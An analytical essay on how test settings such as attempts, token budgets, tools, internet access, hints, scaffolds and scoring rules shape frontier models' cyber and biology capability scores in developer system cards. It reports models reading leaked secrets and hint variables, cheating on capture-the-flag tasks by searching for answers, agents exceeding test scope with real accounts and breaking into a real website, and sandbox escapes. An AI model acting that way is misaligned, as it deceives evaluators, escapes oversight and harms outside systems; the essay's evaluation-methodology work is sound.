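One target was an operating system kernel in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain privileges it should not have had.

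The browser test was less well controlled, because the experts discovered only after Astra's first working attack that the build lacked some production protections. If they had missed this, OpenAI might have counted the attack as a success on a hardened browser. The experts then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded.

That request gave Astra a target but not a method, so it seems consistent with the rule against sharing ideas. Still, the mistake split the task in two, and Astra began the harder part with a working attack of its own. Astra might also have succeeded starting from the official release, but OpenAI doesn't report a run that tested this.

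Irregular's results, also from tests with little guidance, are less alarming. On FrontierCyber, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access, so the tools as well as the targets may explain the different results.

### Hints that nobody meant to give

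Sometimes a test gives away information by accident. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct every time, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim checkpoints of its models had worked it out from an environment variable (a setting stored on the test computer) whose name included "single_true".

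Suppose a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right set of proteins. Five candidates can form 32 different sets, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. If the model can tell from the variable's name that only one protein is correct, it has five possibilities, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. The name therefore supplies about 2.7 bits of information. OpenAI had set its indicative threshold at 30%, so a model could have reached two-thirds of that score without knowing any biology.

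The leak doesn't appear to have inflated the final results. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, both well below what a model would get by using the leak and guessing. OpenAI has retired the test anyway, partly because of the leak.

Accidental hints in cyber ranges can be harder to distinguish from skill, because finding carelessly stored secrets is part of what attackers do. OpenAI found that a logging service in its test infrastructure had exposed secrets to GPT-5.3-Codex in two scenarios. In HTTPS Oracle, the model was supposed to obtain a password by exploiting a flaw in the server's encryption, but it recovered the password from the logs instead. In EDR Evasion, it found a key that let it delete the security alerts that had stopped it from finishing.

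OpenAI fixed the leaks and ran both scenarios again. GPT-5.3-Codex then found the intended flaw in HTTPS Oracle, so it had not needed the leaked password. It failed EDR Evasion, which it had passed earlier because of the leak. OpenAI reports that the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%. Counting the earlier success on EDR Evasion would have raised the figure to 87%.

GPT-5.2-Codex's score in the same comparison still includes a pass of this kind. The model had solved another scenario, Leaked Token, by a route that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI fixed the fault before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed the scenario, but left the older model's pass in the table. Without that pass, GPT-5.2-Codex's score would fall from 8 of 15 scenarios (53%) to 7 (47%).

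## How does access to tools change the score?

A hint gives a model part of the answer, while a tool lets it do work that it couldn't do by writing text alone. A model that can run its own code, for instance, can see that a program fails and fix it, but a model without a computer has to get the program right first time. Evaluators control several kinds of access:

| Access | How it can turn a failure into a pass |
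|---|---|
| Command line | The model runs its work, sees the error and corrects it |
| Specialist software | An existing program does a step that the model does badly |
| Internet | The model looks up documentation and downloads programs, or finds the answers |
| Computing hardware | A long calculation finishes within the time limit |
| Subagents | Several agents work on different parts of the task at once |
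| Memory handling by the scaffold | The model still has a detail from early in the attempt when it needs it |

Specialist software can account for much of a model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes a drug-design test in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 protein-design and bioinformatics programs but no human help. The model chose binding sites, ran the programs and fixed its own errors. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins, and matched or beat experienced human operators. Mythos 5 evidently uses this software well, but only a run without it could show how much the model would have achieved alone.

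A model can fail a test even when it has good software. In one test from the Astra system card, OpenAI asked the model to predict which mutations would appear when a bacteria-infecting virus evolved alongside a plasmid (a small loop of DNA). OpenAI supplied sequence-analysis tools and three families of biological AI models, but Astra missed the threshold of 9.40 with a score of 13.13 (lower is better). Missing data may explain part of the gap. OpenAI set the threshold partly from a baseline that appears to use mutations seen in other lines of the experiment, whereas Astra saw only the line it was predicting.

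Hardware matters most when the task involves training or running another model. If a training job takes 10 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and an ordinary processor is 50 times slower, the job would take almost three weeks on the ordinary processor, far beyond any limit in these tests. SecureBio found that Astra was the first model it had tested to generate designable proteins within the design task's time and compute limits. Some earlier models might have succeeded with more time or compute.

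### Predicting capsid packaging with five sets of resources

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an unusually well-controlled comparison of tools. The task concerns adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which don't cause disease and are used in gene therapies to carry DNA into cells. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, or capsid, each with a short inserted sequence. The model must give the probability that each variant will assemble into a working capsid. Anthropic treats this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new viral parts.

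Anthropic ran the test with five sets of resources:

- reasoning only, with no protein language model and no training data
- ESM-2, an existing protein language model
- public AAV sequences on which to train a new protein language model
- Swiss-Prot, a general collection of protein sequences, for the same purpose
- both collections together

A protein language model learns the patterns in known protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns the patterns in text, so it can flag a change that looks unlike anything in nature. This gives it some ability to predict which variants will fail, even without laboratory results for them.

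The other allowances were the same in all five conditions. Each attempt had 24 hours of tool calls, two million tokens, one high-end GPU, standard machine-learning software and no internet access. The model could submit its predictions only once. Anthropic ran eight attempts per condition, or 40 for each model.

"Reasoning only" is a slightly misleading name, because the model still had a computer and could write programs. The three training conditions included an instruction to train a protein language model, so they supplied a method as well as data. Any score gain in those conditions could have come partly from the instruction.

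Anthropic considers a model notably capable if its average score with reasoning only beats a simple application of ESM-2. This benchmark would make little sense in the second condition, where a model could match ESM-2 by submitting ESM-2's predictions. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmark, so its knowledge of proteins, or its ability to reason about them, was enough to outperform a specialised model used in a basic way.

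The ranking of the models changed with the resources. Mythos 5.1 scored highest of all the models with reasoning only and with Swiss-Prot. With ESM-2 it was about level with Mythos 5, and with either collection that included AAV sequences it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who ran only one condition could have picked a different model as the best. (The differences may be partly luck, with eight attempts per condition.)

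The AAV sequences were hard to use because they came from a different serotype, a natural variety of the virus, and patterns from one serotype may not hold for another. A model that relied on them too heavily could do worse than one without them. When Anthropic looked more closely at Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it found that both recognised the serotype and reasoned sensibly about the misleading data, though in different ways. Anthropic therefore does not interpret the lower score as a loss of dangerous capability.

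The reasoning-only condition is the best test of what the model itself contributes. But anyone can download ESM-2, so the condition that includes it is closer to what a capable person could do with the model. Anthropic set its benchmark using the reasoning-only condition, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how far the model improves on tools that such a person already has.

### Why "exceeds the benchmark" and "below the threshold" can both be true

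OpenAI also tested Astra on AAV packaging with an evaluation from Dyno Therapeutics, and reported that the model scored below its threshold. A reader who put the two results side by side might conclude that Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous than Astra in this respect. The tests are too different to support that:

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Variants to predict | 1,000 | 1,100 |
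| Labelled examples | None | 5,000 |
| Protein language model | ESM-2 in one condition of five | ESM embeddings |
| Hardware | One GPU | Ordinary processor |
| Internet | None | Web search |
| Statistic | AUROC | Spearman correlation |
| Standard to beat | Simple use of ESM-2 | 0.600 |
| Result | Above | 0.528, below |

The labelled examples are probably the largest difference between the two tests. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 AAV sequences with their measured packaging rates, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each sequence. Astra could fit a statistical model to measurements of the property it had to predict, so OpenAI's test mainly measures how well a model can learn from data. Mythos 5.1 had to rely on general knowledge of biology or on sequences without such measurements, which means Anthropic's test mainly measures what the model knows.

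The statistics also measure different things. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working variant gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Spearman correlation compares the full predicted order with the true order. Guessing scores about 0 and a perfect order scores 1. If there are no ties among n variants, and d is the difference between a variant's predicted and true rank, the correlation is

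1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose there are four variants. A and B both work, and A packages better than B. C and D both fail, and D is worse than C. A model predicts the order B, A, D, C. It ranks both working variants above both failed ones, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But every variant is one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. The same predictions would get a perfect score on Anthropic's statistic, the AUROC, but only just reach OpenAI's threshold for the Spearman correlation.

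The standards differ even more than the statistics. OpenAI chose a target of 0.600 with advice from internal and external experts, while Anthropic asked only whether its model did better than ESM-2. OpenAI reports that a simple ESM-2 baseline scores 0.288 on its test. Astra beat that baseline by 0.24, so it would have passed by Anthropic's standard. That pass would have meant less than Anthropic's, because Astra had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from. Mythos 5.1 might also have fallen short if Anthropic had set a demanding target based on expert advice.

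GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 on OpenAI's test, almost the same as Astra, although Astra is much stronger on most other tasks. The scores may be so close because both models fitted similar statistical models to the same data, and the data or the processor limited what either could achieve. Noise in the laboratory measurements might also cap the score. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the test with more examples or a GPU. If the score rose past 0.600, the model would have crossed the threshold with no change in its own ability.

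To compare the two companies' models directly, someone would have to run both on the same version of the test with the same resources. Until then, the results are compatible with either model being better at the task.

### Internet access makes a test more realistic and easier to cheat

AISI left internet access on during its July 2026 cyber-range tests. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI wanted the agents to be able to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

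The same internet connection lets a model look for the answers. AISI checked how often five models cheated on its capture-the-flag tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Common methods included searching online for solutions, which Sol did most, and attacking systems outside the target. AISI regards these rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

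A cheating rate doesn't translate directly into a corrected score. Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs. Suppose a model with that rate captured the flag in 60% of runs. If all the cheating runs succeeded, and none would have succeeded without cheating, its honest success rate would be 47.4%. If cheating never changed the outcome, the rate would still be 60%. An evaluator can narrow the range by blocking the source of the answers and rerunning the tasks where the model cheated.

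Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score for leaked answers on BrowseComp, a harmless test of finding obscure information online. It found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways, blocked the leaked answers, and reran those problems. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered the score nearly four times as much. This correction works when a few identifiable pages contain the answers. It is harder on a hacking task, where a model might find a useful fragment on any of thousands of sites.

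Search is less of a problem when the answers have never been online. Dyno's capsid sequences for Anthropic were unpublished, so a search could have found better methods but probably not the answers.

### The incidents of July 2026

Internet access can also let a model affect real systems. AISI meant its July tests to stay within simulated networks, and its instructions named the networks that the agents could attack. But AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. It thinks a possible cause is that it did not tell them what they could and could not do on the open internet. Two of the events involved Sol, which used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the range. None of this was necessary to complete the task. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

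In the other case OpenAI describes, Irregular meant its capture-the-flag tests to be offline and told the models that they were, but a setup error left the internet connection open. One task used an invented name for its target that happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

Irregular's error affects measurement as well as safety. A report on those runs would have wrongly listed "no internet" as a setting, and any successes may have involved help that Irregular believed it had withheld. Evaluators can check for this by examining network traffic instead of relying on the intended configuration.

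The incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed the same month, but all three involved tests with weaker safeguards than ordinary products have. OpenAI later said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access.

### Comparing offline scores with earlier ones

OpenAI gives two reasons for running ExploitGym offline in September: fewer opportunities to cheat and fewer ways out of the test environment.

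Removing internet access takes away both legitimate help and ways to cheat, so it should normally lower a model's score or leave it unchanged. If an older model scored 30% online and a newer one scores 35% offline, the newer model would probably score at least 5 points higher than the older one under the same conditions. If the newer model scores 28% offline, it could be better or worse than the older one. This reasoning fails if the evaluator compensates for the lost connection by installing extra software beforehand.

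It also fails when other settings change at the same time, as they did between the ExploitGym runs of May and September. Removing package installation would tend to lower the score, and removing the two-hour time limit would tend to raise it. The difference between GPT-5.5's 13.4% in May and Astra's 42.4% in September therefore isn't a clean measure of progress, although it is far too large for package access alone to explain.

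The best way to measure the effect of a rule change is to rerun an older model under the new rules. A drop from 30% to 25% would mean the new rules lowered that model's score by 5 percentage points. A newer model's score might fall by more or less, since a model that learned the documentation in training has less need to look it up. An evaluator can also keep much of the test's realism by storing copies of manuals and common packages inside the test environment, where the model can use them without access to anything outside it.

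Disconnecting a test may not keep a model isolated, because the strongest models can sometimes break out of their environments. OpenAI built a test called Sandbox Bench from software similar to what it uses in its own systems. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and Sol broke one. Astra's 10 included one of the three programs that control traffic leaving an isolated network. OpenAI says its real defences have further layers behind this kind of software.

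Anthropic's models have shown similar behaviour. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low in severity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a larger test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these rates don't predict how often a model would escape during an ordinary evaluation. They do mean that evaluators should record what a model used as well as what it was supposed to have.

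### Changing only the scaffold

Two evaluators can give a model the same tools and still get different scores because their scaffolds present the tools differently. One scaffold might cut off long output just before the line that explains an error. Another might let the model end an attempt too easily, as seems to have happened with one model in the government institutes' joint exercise.

LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compares Claude Opus 5 in two scaffolds, Pi and Claude Code, on ordinary biological data analysis. On short tasks, Claude Code gave slightly higher accuracy but used far more resources. This advantage could disappear under a tight token or cost limit, because Claude Code would reach the limit first. Comparisons between scaffolds should therefore report scores at several budgets.

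On hacking tasks, the closest comparison is Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which a model rewrote its own prompt after each failure. The model scored higher this way than through plain repetition. Its weights and the tasks stayed the same, so the gain came from the scaffold.

Such effects are hard to measure with few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds about half the time and an evaluator makes 100 independent attempts with each of two scaffolds. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 800 attempts each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, but the test costs eight times as much.

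Poor tools can also hold back people using a model. In a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to complete difficult scientific planning tasks with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that teams had significant operational problems, which came from particular products and tool use and not necessarily from the model's ability. No report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Better software might have raised the scores, but Anthropic also found frequent errors of judgement, such as treating minor variations on existing work as new.

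Anthropic similarly says that better scaffolds and prompts partly fixed Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology, but that gaps in the model's knowledge and its ability to generate ideas remained "even with persistent effort". This is stronger evidence of a real limit than a failure with one scaffold would be, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could try only the scaffolds it thought of. OpenAI warns that different scaffolding could bring out abilities its own tests missed.

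## What do developers' system cards say about these settings?

A reader who wants to know which allowances lay behind a score has to look for them in the developer's system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card the same month, so the two show how these developers documented their tests at about the same time. (Anthropic published another card in November, for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz has reviewed at length.)

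The table marks each setting as stated, partly stated or absent. "Absent" means the developer doesn't give the setting where it describes the test. Page numbers refer to the Mythos 5.1 card. The last row refers to OpenAI's description of its Astra run.

| Test | Attempts | Tokens or turns | Time | Information supplied | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (pp. 46–48) | Stated: five in each of two conditions | Stated: 300 turns | Absent | Stated: vulnerable program and patch | Partly: the benchmark's own harness |
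| OSS-Fuzz (pp. 48–49) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: an entry point, no clue to the flaw | Absent |
| Firefox 147 (pp. 49–50) | Stated: five per crash category, averaged | Absent | Absent | Stated: known crashes and a starting point | Partly: a container with Firefox's JavaScript engine |
| ExploitGym (pp. 50–52) | Absent | Absent | Stated: two and six hours | Stated: source code, build settings, triggering input | Partly: a container |
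| Long-form virology (pp. 21–23) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: "agentic" |
| Virology Capabilities Test (pp. 21–24) | Partly: an average over an unstated number | Absent | Absent | Partly: multiple choice, with images | Absent |
| DNA synthesis screening (pp. 22–24) | Partly: an average over an unstated number | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AAV capsid packaging (from p. 30) | Stated: eight per condition | Stated: two million tokens | Stated: 24 hours of tool calls | Stated: five sets of resources | Stated: one GPU, no internet |
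| OpenAI's ExploitGym run | Absent | Partly: a cap, with success plotted against output tokens | Stated: no limit | Stated: source code, description of the flaw, triggering input | Stated: offline, no installation |

Anthropic fully states what information the model received in five of its eight rows. It gives a token or turn limit in only two rows, and a time limit in only two. So a reader can usually tell how much of the problem Anthropic solved for the model in advance, but not how long the model could work on the rest.

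### Biology tests described in earlier cards

For the two virology tests and the DNA test, Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards, which works only if the tests haven't changed since. Anthropic had just updated the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable when both models score far above the experts' average of 0.221. But a reader who compared one model's score from an old card with the other's from the new card could easily misjudge which model was better.

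The missing number of attempts matters more on the DNA test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for 1 of the 10 pathogens, and did so only once. One success was apparently enough for a pathogen to count, so more attempts should raise the score. If a model had a 5% chance per attempt on a given pathogen, it would succeed at least once 23% of the time with five attempts and 64% of the time with twenty. Anthropic doubts that a high score means the designs would work, and plans to drop the test.

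Several scores on these three tests also come from an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less, because refusals were lowering the results. Anthropic doesn't say in the text which scores these are.

The card gives more detail about tests involving people. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Participants in the human-run tests generally had web search and research tools. The card also lists the full limits for two automated tests from Dyno Therapeutics, on RNA design and capsids. Those two tests relate to a capability threshold that Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has not crossed. The virology tests address a lower threshold, which Anthropic already treats its models as having crossed. Anthropic says it may spend less time on a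 threshold once the matching safeguards are in place, which probably explains much of the difference in detail.

That explanation doesn't fit the cyber tests. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but says the model is getting closer to the upper one. Even so, Anthropic reports only some of the test settings.

### What the missing cyber settings could change

OSS-Fuzz is an Anthropic test in which the model must find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and start to exploit it. The version in this card has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. A crash earns 0.2, and taking control of the program earns 1.0. Anthropic compared three models, and each scored above zero in roughly four-fifths of trials. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.0 on 17 targets, Mythos 5 in 13 trials and Opus 5 in 4 trials.

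Anthropic changes units in that comparison, counting "targets" for the new model and "trials" for the older ones. The two are the same only if each target had one trial, and the card doesn't give the number of trials per target. With one trial each, 17 successes would be about 2% of the entry points. Leaving out both the number of attempts and the token budget is a particular problem for OSS-Fuzz, because extra attempts or tokens could change a result this rare by a large factor.

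On Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic reports the number of attempts and states clearly what help the models had. An earlier Claude model had already found the crashes, the prompt told the model which of 50 crash categories to start from, and the test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences. The model also had to survey the available crashes and choose the most useful one, so attempts with different starting points could end in the same exploit. The 245 successes may therefore include far fewer distinct attacks.

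ExploitGym should be the easiest test to compare across companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI used the same 869 challenges. Anthropic reports results at two hours and at six, which shows how much the extra time helped, whereas OpenAI capped tokens instead of time. Neither company reports the number of attempts or whether the targets' protections were on, though Anthropic explains that each challenge can run with or without them.

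Anthropic discloses that each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. A model's score therefore depends on how strictly it judges as well as how well it attacks. The judge had a large effect in the original ExploitGym study, so a lenient one could raise a score more than several extra hours on the task would. Using the same judge for every model would remove this problem.

Results under a time limit also depend on serving speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new models generate output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions, and that an optional fast mode speeds this up by as much as 2.5 times. If Anthropic runs the new models on ExploitGym with the same limits, part of any improvement may come from faster serving.

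### One flaw under both ExploitBench scoring rules

Anthropic and OpenAI also both report ExploitBench results. Each makes five attempts at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, but they turn those attempts into a score in different ways.

The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 achievements, which it calls capability flags. (Unlike the flag in a CTF, these are steps in an attack.) The first is reaching the flawed code and the last is running arbitrary code. Anthropic reports three statistics:

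- the average number of flags per attempt
- the percentage of flags captured on each flaw over three attempts, chosen at random from the five
- the number of attempts that reached full code execution

OpenAI (2026) pools the five attempts and gives a flaw full credit if any one of them reaches code execution.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at one flaw and captures 3, 5, 5, 9 and 14 of the 16 flags. Only the last attempt reaches code execution, and each stronger attempt captures every flag the weaker ones did.

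| Scoring rule | Score on this flaw |
|---|---|
| Average flags per attempt | 7.2 of 16, or 45% |
| Flags captured in any of three random attempts | 31%, 56% or 88%, depending on the draw |
| Attempts that reached code execution | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| OpenAI's pooled rule | 100% |

Five attempts make ten possible groups of three. Six of the groups include the best attempt and score 88%, three have the 9-flag attempt as their best and score 56%, and one has neither and scores 31%. The average over all ten is 72.5%. Much of the luck in which group is picked would cancel out over 41 flaws, but Anthropic could remove it entirely by averaging over every group, as the standard pass@k estimator does. The company may use three attempts to match the public leaderboard, which, according to Anthropic's earlier post on exploit tests, shows the highest tier a model reached in three trials.

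It is also not entirely clear from Anthropic's wording how the percentage is calculated. The table is based on the assumption that a flag counts if any of the three attempts captured it. If Anthropic instead averages the three attempts, the score for this flaw would be between 27% and 58%.

Published scores for a single model differ in the same way. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*, a summary of the original study, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed every step on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. OpenAI's June 2026 launch table for GPT-5.6 listed the same model at 74.2%, according to *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent. Partial credit could easily explain a difference that large.

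OpenAI notes in the Astra card that it has changed its ExploitBench metric since its previous card. Penligent reports that the June table listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5% and Mythos 5 at 78%, and that OpenAI gave Sol 78.5% for the Astra launch. The new metric probably explains at least part of this 5-point rise, though OpenAI may also have made new runs. Comparing Sol's newer score with Mythos 5's older one would put Sol half a point ahead, whereas the June table had it 4.5 points behind. OpenAI was right to disclose the change, but scoring the same Sol attempts under both metrics would have made it much easier to interpret.

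Astra scored 100% under the new rule, which means it reached code execution at least once on each of the 41 flaws. That takes at least 41 successes in 205 attempts, so its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Mythos 5.1 reached full code execution in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%, which falls within that range.

Converting Mythos 5.1's score to OpenAI's rule is just as imprecise. In its plain condition, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 flags per attempt, or 73.8% of the total. OpenAI's rule pools attempts, which together capture at least as many flags as the average attempt does, so Mythos 5.1 would have scored between 73.8% and 100% under it, assuming that OpenAI counts flags in the same way. The published figures are compatible with Astra being much better at this test than Mythos 5.1, slightly better or even worse. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing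 the number of attempts in which Astra reached code execution.

The scoring rule also affects when a test appears saturated. OpenAI describes Astra as saturating ExploitBench, which is true for a score capped at 100%. But if Astra succeeded in only a third of its attempts, its average success rate could still rise substantially, and ExploitBench would still be useful for comparing Astra with its successors.

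### Prompts to keep trying

Anthropic ran ExploitBench under two conditions, each with a limit of 300 turns. In the plain condition, the model made one uninterrupted attempt and could stop at any point. In the other, called AutoNudge, if the model stopped early without reaching full code execution, the software added a message to the same conversation telling the model to keep trying.

Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in the plain condition and 12.61 with AutoNudge. The difference of 0.81 is 5.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the flags that the plain attempts missed. That is a large gain for a message with no technical help, and it exceeds the 3.8-point difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in OpenAI's June table, although that table may use a different statistic.

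The effect on complete exploits is unknown, because Anthropic reports only a combined total of 222 for the two conditions. Each condition had 205 attempts, so the count for either one would have been enough to compare them. An attacker would probably care more about complete exploits than about the average number of flags.

Some of the 0.81 could also be luck, since the two conditions used separate attempts. Anthropic could measure the effect more precisely by comparing, within each AutoNudge attempt, how many flags the model had captured when it first tried to stop with how many it had at the end. The count at the first stop would closely match what the model would have captured without the message.

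AutoNudge prompts a model to keep trying only when its attack is incomplete, so the model could infer from the prompt that it hasn't succeeded yet. This makes AutoNudge a mild form of oracle feedback, even though the prompt gives no hint about the solution. Such feedback is more realistic for hacking than it would be for biology.

These prompts may make a large difference for a model that gives up, but they can't help one that uses all 300 turns. OpenAI thought gpt-5-thinking did worse than a smaller model on its cyber ranges because it stopped sooner. An AutoNudge condition would have tested that explanation directly.

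The AutoNudge score is a better estimate of what a determined attacker could do than the plain score, because anyone can type "keep going" or write a short program that does it automatically. The plain score is closer to what happens when someone gives a model a task and leaves it alone.

Anthropic's results for the two conditions don't include how many attempts ended at the 300-turn limit. Bollwerk reports that the original study gave all nine of its models that limit, so keeping it made Anthropic's results easier to compare with earlier ones. But OpenAI attributed Sol's low score on a version of ExploitBench with newer flaws to the same limit. If many of Mythos 5.1's failed attempts also ran out of turns, its 54% success rate partly reflects the limit, and more encouragement would not have removed that effect.

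### From pass@12 to pass@1

Developers used to report scores that counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. OpenAI reported pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic reported pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models often failed these tasks, and counting any success made evaluators less likely to miss a rare one.

The same rule makes a test look saturated early. If every task is equally hard, a model needs only a 32% chance of success per attempt to score 99% on pass@12, and only 14% to score 99% on pass@30.

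Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench at pass@30, according to AI World, and Anthropic's system card for the model called the benchmark saturated. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview scored 100% at pass@1, with ten attempts at each of 35 tasks. The older model could have reached its score by succeeding on one attempt in seven, while Mythos Preview succeeded on all 350. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 350 successes in a row would put that chance above 99.1% with 95% confidence.

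Cybench has 40 tasks, so Anthropic left out five. If Mythos Preview had failed all five, its score would have been 87.5%, which is still very high but would not have supported the claim that the model had exhausted the benchmark.

Both companies have since retired these tests as saturated, and Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, for the same reason. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 added ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, though only ExploitGym is among the four capability tests in the Mythos 5.1 card. Epoch AI explains that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were so close to the maximum that they could hide a large gap in exploit development. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later revealed that gap.

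Developers could also get more use out of an old test by tightening its limits. A model that solves every Cybench task on the first attempt might not do so with a tenth of the tokens, and two models with perfect scores might differ widely at that budget. This would measure efficiency rather than maximum capability, but it would take little extra work because evaluators can truncate existing runs.

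Some of the replacements may not last long either. Anthropic reported results for Mythos 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery, a set of 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. That leaves only about 190 for later models to find. Because the flaws are public, a model may also reproduce some from its training data, which no limit on time or tokens would prevent.

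### Google's estimates of an attacker's costs

For its November 2025 risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact cyberattacks, then considered how far AI could reduce those costs. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of company documents, the later card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capability but not its Critical Capability Level.

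In an assessment of this kind, the number of attempts and the token budget are part of the result. Suppose a step normally costs an attacker $20,000 in expert time, and each attempt by a model costs $80. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the attacker should expect to spend $800. At a success rate of 0.5%, the expected cost is $16,000, only $4,000 less than the expert time. An evaluator who made enough attempts would record the step as solved in both cases.

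The calculation applies only to an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a success. Still, if a developer publishes the success rate and cost of a single attempt, readers can make their own estimate, which they can't do from a list of solved tasks.

### Why developers leave settings out

Security is the most serious reason for withholding information. Anthropic said in its post on Mythos Preview that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and that publishing their details would be irresponsible. OpenAI withheld the names of the products in its expert-led tests of Astra for a similar reason.

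This is a good argument for withholding the flaws, the targets and the exploits, but not for withholding the number of attempts. Knowing that a model had five attempts and 300 turns wouldn't help anyone break into a browser. OpenAI still reported similar details about Astra's browser attack, including how long it took and how many agents could work on it.

Publishing these settings helps attackers to some extent by giving them a rough idea of how large a budget to use, especially if it reveals an unusual method of running the model that greatly improves its results. But attackers can learn whether a larger budget helps by trying one, whereas readers of a system card usually can't repeat the test.

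Hints are harder to disclose safely, because a developer might have to publish part of a dangerous procedure to describe exactly what an evaluator told a model in a virology test. The developer could instead give only the type of help, as OpenAI did for its cyber ranges. A label such as "rough plan" would not reveal the plan's contents.

Developers' reasons for keeping test questions private don't explain the missing limits either. Published questions can end up in training data, and some questions belong to another company. But Anthropic gives every setting in the table for the capsid test, which uses Dyno's unpublished sequences, while both companies leave out the number of attempts for ExploitGym, which is public.

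The remaining possible reason for omitting the settings is length. A card of more than 200 pages is already hard to use, and referring to an earlier card is a sensible way to shorten it, but the settings for all the tests in a card would fit in a table of about half a page. The Mythos 5.1 card has an appendix listing the websites blocked for Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test with no direct bearing on catastrophic risk, so Anthropic evidently had room for this kind of detail.

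An early announcement may omit test settings because the developer plans to publish them later. Before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI published an update on its preparations and said it would give more details of its tests in the system card at launch. Readers can reasonably wait for the card in such cases, but if the card itself omits a setting, a fuller document usually doesn't follow.

None of these reasons explains the gaps in the table's cyber rows well. A more ordinary explanation is that developers write up each test separately, and each team reports the settings that seemed important when it ran the test. The team running ExploitGym at Anthropic would naturally think about hours because the original study limited hours, while anyone working with ExploitBench would think about turns. If so, reporting a fixed list of settings for every test would close most of the gaps without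 requiring developers to reveal anything sensitive.

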